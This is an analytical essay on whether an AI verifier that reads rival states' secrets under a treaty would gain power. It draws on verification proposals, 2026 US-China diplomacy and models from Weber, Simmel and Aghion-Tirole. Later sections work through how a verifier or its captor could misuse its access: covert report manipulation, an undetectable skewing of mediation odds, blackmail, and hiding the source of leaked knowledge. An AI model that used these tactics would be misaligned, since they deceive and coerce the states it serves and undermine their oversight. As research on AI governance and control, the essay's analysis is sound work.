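# The information advantage of an AI verifier that sees every party's secrets

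## What an AI verifier would do and what it would be shown

An AI verifier is an AI system that checks whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The parties might be states under a treaty, or companies that have promised each other to respect a safety rule. Each party gives the system access to its confidential data, and the system tells the others only whether that party complies. Researchers have sketched systems of this kind, and a small prototype exists. As far as the public record shows, none has yet read the secrets of rival states, so any argument about the political effects is hypothetical.

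Such a system would come to know things about each party that no other party knows. People disagree about whether this would give it power, in particular whether an information advantage leads to leverage. An information advantage means knowing things that bear on the parties' decisions and that they do not know. Leverage is the ability to change what a party does by using, withholding or threatening to use information. A priest who hears the confessions of a whole village has a large information advantage over it, but he has no leverage as long as he does not act on what he hears. The verifier's operator is whoever runs its hardware and software and can change or read it. An operator who can read the data has the same information advantage as the verifier.

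### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. States can do some of this without each other's cooperation. Satellites and other remote sensors, which arms-control diplomats call national technical means, will reveal a new data centre and the power lines that feed it, and spies can provide more information. Neither will reliably reveal what the chips inside are computing, so checking that requires the state under scrutiny to grant some kind of access.

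A party that opens itself to inspection may reveal secrets that others can use against it, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who visit a military base to examine nuclear weapons also learn about the base's capabilities and weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would learn how his regime protected itself and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in large part because effective inspection would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. The tradeoff is worst when the information is highly sensitive and the inspection reveals much that is unrelated to the agreement. It disappears if a check proves compliance and reveals nothing else, or if foreign intelligence services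 already have everything the check would expose.

A second difficulty, proving that something is absent, favors wider access. A state can prove that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, or that no team anywhere in the country is doing forbidden work, it has to supply a lot of evidence of different kinds. Many of the promises that rivals might want from each other about AI are promises not to do something, such as conduct secret training runs or try to build superintelligence. A verifier's finding that no one has broken such a promise is more credible the more the verifier has read.

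Software looks better than a human inspector here. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that people remember what they see, but programmers can write code that neither stores nor transmits anything beyond what the job requires, and every party can inspect every byte of that code. This argument is strong for short, fixed programs but weaker for a large language model, because nobody can tell from the model's billions of numerical weights how it will behave on a new document.

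### Forethought's AI auditor

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), a set of design ideas for tools that would help groups make and keep agreements, describes how an AI verifier could work. Organisation A wants to convince organisation B of something about A's conduct without handing over its files. The two jointly engage an AI auditor and specify the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of A's data and asks for more if something important seems to be missing. It then sends both organisations a report that gives its conclusions on the agreed questions and states how far it is satisfied that it had good access and that nobody tried to distort the result. The auditor's servers then delete A's data, though deletion may not achieve what the parties hope.

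Forethought imagines the auditor keeping a web of hypotheses, raising or lowering the probability of each as evidence comes in, and probing the data to settle the doubtful ones. In more ambitious versions, the parties would not need to trust any third party, because the hardware would give them grounds to believe that the right program was running and that nothing could leak. Robots might even visit A's offices and interview its employees. Forethought considers all this technically hard, since the useful versions need very high reliability, and proposes starting with more modest uses. A company in a lawsuit could show that it had held back only legally privileged documents, or a firm could show investors that it is viable without disclosing detailed accounts.

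In the sketch, the verifier examines only A, to reassure B, but rivals under a treaty would each want the other examined. If the same system examines both, and any information from the first examination carries over to the second, the system will have an information advantage over every party because it has seen both sides' files.

### From hashed logs to war plans

"All of A's data" is about the most a verifier could be shown. Most proposals involve far less, and it helps to rank them by how much the verifier would see.

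Hashed computing logs are at the bottom of the scale. A hash is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the file. In the scheme that Harack describes, a state's chips produce cryptographic commitments of roughly this kind as they work. The state later brings its original data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There, the commitments show whether the data are genuine, and a program checks the data against the rules. A verifier that holds only the hashes learns almost nothing about the data. But the program in the neutral centre processes the data themselves, so the scheme stays at the bottom of the scale only if that program releases only a verdict and keeps nothing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar scheme, in which taps are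 placed on the network that connects a developer's servers, and a closed auditing environment controls what information gets out.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to limit the size of AI training runs, and that its members track AI chips to check that everyone complies. A verifier of such an agreement would learn how many chips each side has and where they are. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces that count those chips as part of their strength will not want the locations known, since even a cyber attacker could use that information. The verifier would have some information advantage, but a narrow one, because the agreement entitles the other side to know much of this anyway and rival intelligence services will often have a rough version already.

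Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous AI research, and nobody can check a research ban by counting chips. Somebody, or something, has to look at experiments, code and internal discussion. The information advantage begins to matter at this grade, because a party's staff messages show things an inventory doesn't: what the party intends, how far along it is, what it believes about its rivals and which of its public claims its own engineers doubt. A rival that learned these things would change its plans, which is a fair test of whether a secret bears on decisions.

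The most sensitive secrets an AI verifier might be shown are military and negotiating secrets. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most sensitive work and that treaties may have to cover that work. Another of Forethought's designs involves negotiating secrets. In it, a neutral AI mediator receives each side's private position, does not pass it on, and searches for a deal. Suppose one state would accept any cap on its chips above 400,000, while its rival would tolerate any cap up to 600,000. Any cap between those figures would make a deal, but each state knows only its own limit. The mediator has both limits, so it can choose which of those caps to propose. This advantage depends on the accuracy of the data the AI is given, and Forethought cautions that a party will sometimes do better by misrepresenting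 its position, even to a neutral mediator.

### What it keeps and how freely it reports

The designer of an AI verifier chooses what it sees, what it keeps and how much discretion it has in reporting. The prototype in *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* shows how tightly that discretion can be limited. Both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. A language model with public weights then runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs code out of the machine owner's reach. The parties get attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software the machine is running, and they send their data in encrypted form. Only the agreed outputs leave the environment. Ordinary fixed code can limit the output to a single bit per run, a yes or a no, perhaps once a week.

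Forethought's auditor has much wider discretion. It chooses what to ask for, weighs conflicting evidence and writes up its conclusions, including its own view of how good its access was. It could therefore mislead in many more ways than a system that outputs one bit a week, though the one-bit system could still mislead. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* imagines a model with secret weights that raises a false alarm only when a company uses a certain training technique. The company would win its appeal, but the alarm would still have revealed that it used the technique.

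Discretion is also much of the reason for using an AI. A fixed yes-or-no question catches only the violations its drafters foresaw. Catching others requires noticing what looks odd and investigating it. The same post acknowledges this by giving human auditors the task of finding questions nobody had thought to ask.

Giving the verifier memory involves a similar tradeoff. The post describes a variant for companies that monitor their customers for misuse of AI, in which the logs are kept encrypted and only the sealed box can decrypt them. The logs are kept because a series of individually harmless queries can add up to a dangerous one, and a monitor that sees one message at a time will miss it. A treaty violation spread over several months would look much the same. The post acknowledges that this is no longer zero retention, since the logs exist and poor security could expose them.

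In principle, the parties can choose separately what a verifier reads, how long it keeps that information and how much it can say. For example, one verifier could read war plans, delete them within the hour and answer only yes or no, while another might read nothing more secret than chip counts but keep ten years of them and write long reports. Each restriction that shrinks the verifier's information advantage, or the room to exploit it, also reduces the parties' ability to catch cheating.

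### Where matters stood in November 2026

Governments are not close to doing any of this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), expected the governments to use it to report events such as an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to share. Each government decides what it sends through the channel, and no outsider reads its files.

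On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover testing advanced models before release and ways to preserve human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. No separate session of the dialogue appears to have been publicly reported by 21 November.

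Bessent was more specific in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, but he named no way of checking it. Checking it would require seeing inside military command systems, which is the highest level on the scale of access.

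Researchers are mainly working on ways to show outsiders less. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how the two countries could turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that each can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity. Their abstract mentions no AI system that would read either country's secrets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University, relies on tamper-evident records and on cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and withhold model weights, training data and customer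 data.

Proposals to embed outside evaluators in AI companies would instead widen access, but for people rather than an AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already placed a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) inside Anthropic. *Auditor in a box* proposes building on this. An evaluator with access to a company's data and part of its code would work out which questions are worth asking, leave automated checks behind, and return periodically to confirm that the checks were still connected to the real systems. An organisation with staff inside several competing companies would have an information advantage over all of them even before any AI was used.

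Software has also been tested on private data from more than one organisation. In a demonstration Harack reports, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran mutually inspected code without sharing the data with each other. He thinks the method could work at scale today for commercial models, but doubts that the underlying hardware would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

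In the two remaining cases, an AI system itself reads one party's secrets on another's behalf. Forethought's auditor exists only as a sketch. The auditor in a box runs, but its developers call it a basic prototype that is not yet fit for regular use. They say that deploying it between the United States and China would need much more careful thought about weaknesses in its hardware and software.

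## The case that seeing every party's secrets confers power

Suppose that engineers fix those weaknesses and ten states let one AI verifier read every file it asks for. Under the treaty it has no army, no budget and no vote, and it cannot order anybody to do anything. The case that it would be powerful anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The verifier knows each party's secrets.
2. It alone can combine them.
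3. The parties act on what it says.

Conclusion: the verifier can influence the parties without holding any formal power.

The first premise holds for a verifier that reads staff messages and war plans, but not for one that sees only hashes. The third premise is hard to deny, because states would set up a verifier to act on its findings. The treaty has failed if the verifier reports that a rival is secretly training a forbidden model and nobody responds.

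Even so, the argument needs a fourth premise, that the verifier or somebody who controls it has some choice about what to report, when to report it or to whom. People act on thermometer readings, but a thermometer has no power over them because it cannot choose which temperature to display. The fourth premise is true of any verifier with as much discretion as Forethought's auditor. With it, the argument shows that the verifier or whoever controls it could influence the parties, but it does not show that they would do so.

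### What the verifier learns by combining files

Ten parties form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Each party knows its own side of the nine pairs it belongs to but neither side of the other 36, apart from what its spies have learned about them. The verifier knows both sides of all 45. With twenty parties, the verifier would read twice as many files but know both sides of 190 pairs.

The number of pairs matters only if two files together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. Suppose State A's maintenance records show that a computing cluster produced corrupted results for six weeks one spring, and that A's engineers blamed a bad batch of memory chips. State B's cyber command records show that it planted code in that cluster the same spring to corrupt calculations, but never found out whether the code ran. Anyone who reads both files can infer that B's code probably caused the corruption.

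Either state would change its plans if it learned this. A might retaliate, and B might try the same thing again. If the treaty only limits the size of training runs, it doesn't require the verifier to tell anyone about the sabotage.

The word "alone" in the second premise is a slight exaggeration. A well-placed spy in B's cyber command could give A the information it lacks, and an operator who can read the data can also combine the files. The argument still holds as long as the parties cannot routinely combine each other's secrets themselves.

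### Officials who know more than their masters

The idea that knowledge gives servants power over their masters is much older than AI. Max Weber, a German sociologist writing in the early twentieth century, thought that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or a whole electorate, is normally an amateur compared with his trained officials. He thought absolute monarchs were in the weakest position, because they got their information only from their officials, whereas a constitutional king could compare it with what critics said in public. When Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the abolition of serfdom, for example, his officials ignored him.

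Weber also thought that officials work to preserve this advantage. In a passage that Harper's translated in *Weber* (2009), he calls the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention and says that officials defend it fanatically, even where secrecy has no practical purpose. He says they also resist a parliament's attempts to gather its own expertise, because a badly informed parliament is powerless. The equivalent under a treaty would be an operator who encouraged states to cut back their own satellites and spies, arguing that the verifier had made them unnecessary.

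Only the master's dependence on a single source for facts he cannot get elsewhere carries over to the verifier's case. Frederick's officials could frustrate him because they carried out his orders as well as informing him, and a verifier carries out no orders. Weber also denied that being indispensable is enough to make anyone powerful, since otherwise slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their work. A verifier might therefore not gain power merely because a treaty is unworkable without it.

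### Third parties who profit from a quarrel

Unlike Weber's officials, who served one master, a verifier would stand between rivals. Georg Simmel points out in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* that a group of two has no majority to override either member, but a majority becomes possible once a third joins. When two governments accuse each other of cheating, it is one's word against the other's. If a verifier finds against one of them, that government is outnumbered two to one.

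A third party can also benefit from the quarrel itself. In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel applies the Latin saying that when two quarrel, the third rejoices. His examples are small states and small political parties, which owe their power to conflict between larger ones. When the larger powers are evenly matched, even a weak third party can decide the outcome. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* distinguishes this opportunist from a mediator, who serves the group, and from a ruler who divides the others in order to rule. Such a ruler takes a more active part in setting them against each other.

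The verifier's knowledge would let it exploit the parties that the treaty meant it to mediate between. Suppose A is rushing to build a more capable model because it believes B is a year ahead. B's files show that B is actually behind, and is rushing because it believes A is a year ahead. A mediator would look for a way to tell them both. But if the verifier or its operator benefited from the rivalry, perhaps because it made their services more valuable, they would gain by saying nothing. A treaty that required reports only on chip counts would not oblige them to speak.

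### Surveillance from the hub of a network

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) make a similar argument about financial and communications networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are and nobody gains much by leaving on their own. States that control a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people can watch everyone else. The information helps a state understand its adversaries' intentions, counter their moves and negotiate with them. Lawfare gives the example of SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international transfers. After September 2001, SWIFT data helped the United States target organisations that funded terrorist groups.

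A state that controls a hub can also cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, covers both effects with one definition, in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others.

A verifier that reads ten states' files is a hub as soon as it starts work. It would be hard to replace, since a competitor would have to persuade all ten states to switch together. It could also become a chokepoint, for example if states needed its certificate of compliance to buy advanced chips.

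In Farrell and Newman's theory, however, states gain the power. A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies capable of exploiting it. They argue that the United States can make internet companies hand over information but lacks the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. European privacy laws also make it harder for European governments to exploit data held by internet companies. Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together. The theory gives good reason to worry about the country that hosts a verifier's servers, but much less reason to think that the verifier itself would become powerful, since SWIFT's data gave power to the US government rather than to the banks' representatives who run SWIFT.

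### A model of real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a way to work out how much influence to expect, which Weber, Simmel, and Farrell and Newman say little about. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. The theory builds on Weber's, and in both, effective control depends on who is better informed.

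In the model, a principal and an agent, such as a chief executive and a division manager, can carry out one of several projects or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. Some would turn out so badly that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The agent investigates and, with probability e, learns what every project is worth; otherwise he learns nothing. The principal investigates separately and succeeds with probability E. The agent then recommends a project, and the principal can overrule him.

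If her investigation succeeds, she picks her own favourite and his recommendation makes no difference. If it fails and his succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because her only alternatives are to do nothing or to choose blindly. His recommendation therefore decides the matter with probability

e × (1 − E).

In a treaty, the model's agent is the verifier and its principal is a state. Suppose the state has to respond to a rival's unexplained purchase of chips. It could protest, demand an inspection, suspend its own obligations or let the matter go. Suppose also that the verifier knows enough to judge 95% of the time (e = 0.95). If the state can find out for itself only 10% of the time (E = 0.1), the verifier's recommendation decides the response with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the state has good intelligence and E = 0.6, the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

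These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured e or E for a real treaty. The verifier has the same information in both cases, but its real authority differs by more than half because the state's information differs. Even an extremely well-informed verifier would have little real authority over a state that could usually find out for itself.

A good verifier reduces a state's reasons to find out the facts for itself. In the model, the state is the principal and the verifier is the agent. The principal gains B from her favourite project and expects αB from the agent's favourite, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. If E is the probability that she learns the facts herself and e is the probability that the agent learns them, each extra unit of E is worth (1 − αe)B to her, before the cost of investigating. With e = 0.95, that is 0.525B when α = 0.5,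 but only 0.145B when α = 0.9. The more a state trusts the verifier, the less its own intelligence work is worth to it. If it cuts that work, E falls and the verifier's real authority rises, so the verifier could gain power by doing its job well, without anybody intending it.

Time pressure also increases the agent's real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who has to decide quickly investigates less and is more likely to approve whatever the agent recommends. A government that thought its rival was weeks from a breakthrough would be under this kind of pressure.

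Having ten principals could strengthen or weaken oversight of the verifier. Partners who share the same interests and split the returns may check less overall, because each is tempted to leave the checking to the others. Treaty members have different interests, so each has a reason to investigate for itself. But Aghion and Tirole note that in more collegial bodies an agent may be able to play several principals against each other.

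A verifier differs from Aghion and Tirole's agent in one way that favours the states. The agent puts in less effort when he expects to be overruled, so a principal who supervises him closely gets fewer ideas from him. A program does not respond this way, so states could invest in their own intelligence and keep E high without making the verifier worse at its job.

The model also assumes that α is greater than zero, meaning the principal expects to gain on average by taking the agent's advice. Aghion and Tirole say the principal will defer only if the agent is much better informed and the objectives of the two are not too opposed. If a state thinks the verifier works for its enemies, it will ignore the advice, and the verifier will have no real authority over it, however much the verifier knows.

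This limits the power that comes from advice. A verifier can move a state only towards outcomes that the state expects to be better than ignoring the verifier, but it may have many such outcomes to choose from. The mediator that knew both states' limits on chips could propose any cap between them, and both states would do better to accept than to walk away. One state might still get a much worse cap than it could have had.

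Rivals might also disagree about α. Suppose that following bad advice would hurt a state four times as much as following good advice would help it. The state should then follow the verifier only if it is more than 80% confident that the advice is good. If one state is 90% confident and another is 70% confident, the verifier would have authority over only the first.

### Who would hold the advantage

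So far "the verifier" has meant whoever benefits from what the AI knows. That could be the AI itself, its operator, or a party that has secretly taken control of the system, and each would need different things to use that knowledge as leverage.

The AI itself would have to meet the most conditions to use this power. It would have to retain what it learned from one party's files while working on another's, and have enough discretion over its reports to influence the parties. It would also need a goal that such influence would serve, which reading secrets would not give it. If it met all these conditions, it could steer the parties through its ordinary reports without an accomplice. To do more, it would need people willing to act for it or access to other computer systems.

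An operator already has goals, such as keeping its contract and budget, and its staff are citizens of particular countries. To gain the information advantage, it needs a way to read the data or alter the software, which trusted execution environments and attestation are meant to prevent. If those protections fail, the operator has the advantage even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Weber's account fits the operator better than the AI, because an operator is an organisation of officials with careers and an interest in being needed.

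A party could capture the verifier by hiding a flaw in its software, by recruiting one of the operator's employees, or by using its legal power over the country where the servers are. Such a party would have the least difficulty using what it learned, because it already has an intelligence service to interpret the files, and diplomats and armed forces to act on them. Knowing a rival's limits in a negotiation would give it an advantage even if it never influenced the verifier's reports.

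The captor's main problem would be hiding where its knowledge came from. If it acted on something it could have learned only from the verifier, the other nine states might realize this and withdraw their data. It would therefore do best to act only on secrets its own spies could plausibly have discovered.

Of these possibilities, capture by a party requires the fewest new assumptions, since states already spy on each other and a verifier would be an exceptionally valuable target. An AI pursuing its own goals requires the most. The distinction also matters for designing defences, because hardware that shuts out the operator and every party would not stop the AI itself from misusing its access.

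### Threats to disclose

Any of these holders might use its knowledge quietly, by choosing what to report and when, which economists have studied in formal models. It might also turn to open blackmail, which here means a demand backed by a threat to reveal something true that the victim wants hidden. State B in the sabotage example is an obvious target, since the blackmailer need only threaten to tell A why its cluster failed.

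A blackmail victim complies to avoid a loss, whether or not it trusts the blackmailer's advice or shares the blackmailer's interests. Aghion and Tirole's principal, by contrast, follows the agent's advice because she expects to gain from it. A verifier or captor that had lost all real authority could therefore still have leverage through blackmail.

Whether a blackmail victim should comply depends on what the victim expects to happen next. Suppose that the victim, B, puts the harm from disclosure at 100 and thinks the chance of disclosure is 60% if it refuses and 20% if it complies. Complying lowers the expected harm from 60 to 20, so B should agree to any demand that harms it by less than 40. If B thinks that the blackmailer will keep a copy and probably leak it anyway, the gap between the two chances shrinks, and B has less reason to comply. This is a serious weakness of blackmail with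 digital files, because nobody can easily prove that they have kept no copy.

The AI would also need a private way to deliver its demand to B and a way to reach A that B could not block. A system that can only answer yes or no to an agreed question has little opportunity to do either. Forethought's auditor has more opportunity, since it could put the threat in a request for more data and the disclosure in its report.

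B could respond by publishing the demand. Every party would then have grounds to shut the verifier down, so an AI or an operator that made a threat would risk its whole position for one concession. But B might hesitate, because publishing would prompt everyone to ask what it was hiding. A captor would risk less, since it could make the threat in its own name and say its spies had found the secret. Researchers have begun to use staged scenarios to test how readily an AI would try blackmail.

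Aghion and Tirole mention a subtler kind of blackmail in a footnote. An agent with the right to decide may know that he and the principal want the same thing. He might hide this from her so that he can credibly threaten to choose something else unless she pays him. A mediator that knew two states' chip limits overlapped could try something similar. It could let each state believe that the other would never agree, then ask for a favour in return for a deal.

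## The case that a neutral verifier remains a servant

The opposing view is that a verifier could know every party's secrets and still do only the job the parties gave it. Its proponents usually start from the harm that distrust does. Rival states arm, race and sometimes fight even when an agreement would leave both better off, partly because neither will show the other what it has. A trustworthy system that could see both sides' secrets would remove that obstacle, so on this view its information advantage is the reason to have it.

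### What rivals lack

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, is about the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. The essay borrows two explanations from political science for why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. A state cannot bind itself to keep its promises once its rival has disarmed, and states hide or misrepresent the private information they would need to find a deal. According to the essay, they lack an enforcer that can detect and punish cheating and safely receive and check private information. Within a country, the government does this, which is why people can rely on contracts, but rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust to do it. An AI might fill this role because it could offer stronger guarantees than any human institution that it would stick to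 fixed rules.

This enforcer would control weapons, so it would hardly be a servant. The essay predicts that the process will end with a single holder of military power over the whole world, which could keep that power indefinitely. The essay therefore supports the claim that rivals could trust an AI with their secrets, but not that the AI would stay weak.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change economies and governments, discusses more modest arrangements in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI could help nations coordinate. Shulman argues that if slowing down would avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, every government would gain by spending one to three years on the most dangerous stretch of AI development instead of a few months. Governments may still race because they don't see the danger, or doubt that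 their rivals see it. An experiment that caught an AI planning to seize power would make each government want a deal more and expect its rivals to want one too, because they would all be looking at the same evidence. Mutual transparency would then let each side keep its promises for as long as it saw the others keeping theirs. Shulman worries that this cooperation could fail later, when safety work has cut the apparent risk to 1% or 0.1% and governments start treating it as zero.

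Experiments on AI systems don't require anyone to read a rival's secrets, but mutual transparency might. In a later interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Shulman discussed how the United States and China could both come to trust the same model. He thinks this would be fairly easy once AI is a mature technology, because each country could train its own system from textbook knowledge and get its own advice. It is much harder while one country is well ahead. The country behind cannot assess the leader's model, and the leader may refuse to share the model's weights because they give it much of its bargaining power.

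### A mediator that hides what it hears

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) formally models how a third party that knows everyone's secrets could help. In the model, two states dispute a prize. Each is either strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and war would shrink it to 80. Two evenly matched states would each expect 40 from a war. A strong state fighting a weak one would expect 65 and leave its rival 15. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength then expects (65 + 40) / 2 = 52.5 from fighting, so it will turn down an even split. Asking the states how strong they are doesn't solve the problem, because a weak state can claim to be strong.

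The mediator meets each state privately, asks whether it is strong and keeps the answer secret. It then either proposes a division, which either state may reject, or walks away. With these numbers, Hörner and colleagues' formulas give the following rule:

- If both say they are weak, propose 50–50.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, propose 65–35 with probability 7/9 and 50–50 with probability 2/9.
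- If both say they are strong, propose 50–50 with probability 1/3. Otherwise walk away, and war follows.

A strong state offered 50 cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Under this rule, the chance that the rival is weak is (2/9) / (2/9 + 1/3) = 40%. Fighting would bring an expected 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 40 = 50, so the state has no reason to reject the offer. If the mediator had revealed that the rival was weak, the strong state would have fought, because fighting a weak rival brings 65.

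The rule also removes the gain from bluffing. A weak state that tells the truth gets 50 against a weak rival and 38.3 on average against a strong one, or about 44.2 overall. If it claims to be strong, it gets 61.7 against a weak rival but only 26.7 against a strong one, because the mediator often withdraws, so its overall payoff is still about 44.2.

War breaks out only when both states are strong and the mediator leaves, which happens with probability 1/4 × 2/3, or 16.7%. Direct talks raise the risk to 21.4%. If the states announce their strength to each other, a strong state that hears its rival is weak will always hold out for 65. That makes bluffing more tempting, so talks between two states that both claim to be strong have to collapse six times in seven to discourage it.

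Mediation has an advantage over direct talks only under some conditions, such as when war would be very costly. Hörner and colleagues also assume a mediator that is unbiased, has no information of its own and wants only to make war less likely.

Above all, they assume that the mediator is committed to its rule. When both states say they are strong, the mediator knows that each would prefer 50 to the 40 it expects from war, so it will be tempted to propose 50–50 every time. But if weak states expected that, they would all claim to be strong, since bluffing would bring them about 55.8. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to walking away may do no better than direct talks.

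Commitment also answers part of the argument that the verifier would be powerful. A committed mediator knows both states' secrets, alone can combine them, and changes what the states do. But it can't choose what to propose, because the states accepted the rule in advance. A strong state will sometimes settle for 50 when it could have had 65, but on average it gets 52.5, which is what it would expect from fighting. Software may suit this role better than a diplomat, who can only promise to walk out, because both states could use attestation to check that the agreed program is running.

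A verifier that could read each state's real strength from its files would do even better in this model. The mediator walks away only to deter lies, and lying to the verifier would fail. The verifier could openly propose 65–35 to a mismatched pair and 50–50 to an equal one, and every state would accept. But this would expose weak states' weakness, the kind of disclosure that makes them reluctant to open their files.

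### No army and no vote

A verifier under a treaty cannot compel anyone. A state that dislikes the verifier's findings can ignore them, withdraw its data or leave the treaty. This limit rules out crude forms of domination.

But Hörner and colleagues' own result makes it hard to argue that a verifier without force must be weak. They find that an arbitrator who can impose a settlement keeps the peace no more often than their mediator does, so good management of information can make "enforcement power entirely redundant". A mediator with other aims could use the same technique. Suppose somebody secretly raised the chance of an even split between a strong state and a weak one from two in nine to four in nine. A strong state offered 50 would then have a 57% chance of facing a weak rival, and fighting would bring it 54.3 on average. But it would still believe that the chance was 40%, so it would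 accept, and wealth would move from strong states to weak ones without any threat.

States might also arm the verifier. *Freeing Thucydides* treats control of weapons as part of the solution, because an unenforced promise does little to protect a state that has disarmed. The more a treaty relies on the verifier to punish cheating as well as report it, the less reassuring it is that the verifier has no army.

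### What a verifier has to lose

A verifier is useful only while the parties believe it. If ten states rely on its reports and one of them proves that the verifier lied, the other nine will doubt everything else it has told them. An operator that wants to keep its contract therefore has a strong reason to be honest.

How strong depends on the chance of exposure. Let G be what the operator gains from a misreport, R what it loses if the parties find out, and d the probability that they do. Misreporting pays only if

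G > d × R.

If the parties' trust is worth 100 to the operator and a misreport would gain it 10, reputation keeps it honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 10%.

That chance varies widely with the kind of misconduct. A state that the verifier falsely accuses knows immediately that the accusation is false, though it may have to open its files to convince anyone else. If the verifier overlooks a violation, the guilty state will keep quiet, and its rivals may not learn of it for years. A true report that omits something important contains no false statement to expose. The change in the mediator's odds would be very hard to spot, since 50–50 is a permitted proposal for every pair of states. Even when a false report comes to light, the operator can call it an honest mistake, which is more plausible if the system makes such mistakes anyway.

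Reputation also restrains only those who care about the future. A state that had captured the verifier and planned to use it once, on the eve of a war, would lose little when the others found out. The AI itself might have no stake in being trusted next year. Reputation is therefore a good safeguard mainly against an operator that tells checkable lies.

### Keeping one's own eyes

States have seldom left verification to others when they could do it themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* analyses 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among three or more parties, they inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, while a body set up by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26% and an outside body in 21%.

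Uppsala University (2026) also describes the best-known example of states watching each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

A state with its own inspectors, satellites and spies can catch some of a verifier's errors, and it doesn't have to act on every report. This may be the best of the practical safeguards, because it works no matter who is misusing the verifier. But an agreement among ten states would fall in the group of agreements whose parties rely on others nearly half the time. Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests that the more a state trusts the verifier, the less it will invest in finding things out for itself.

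States' own checks are also weakest where a verifier would be most useful. Inspectors at a factory gate learn fairly little about the rest of a country's defences, but elsewhere transparency compromises security more. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that practitioners and scholars recognise the connection between monitoring and intelligence collection, though monitoring bodies tend to dislike the label. Rivals would consider an AI verifier mainly to check things they would never let each other's inspectors see, such as a weapons laboratory's internal messages.

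If the verifier's data-centre counts matched a state's own satellite pictures for ten years, that would be some evidence that the system was sound. It would not show that the system was reporting honestly on what the chips were computing, because a dishonest operator would take particular care to be accurate in the reports that everyone could check.

### A servant without ambitions

Weber's officials had careers to advance and offices to defend, but an AI need not have either. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI could be more transparent than people, because its makers can examine how it works and show this to one another. They can also train it to have particular goals, which no government can do nearly as precisely with its officials.

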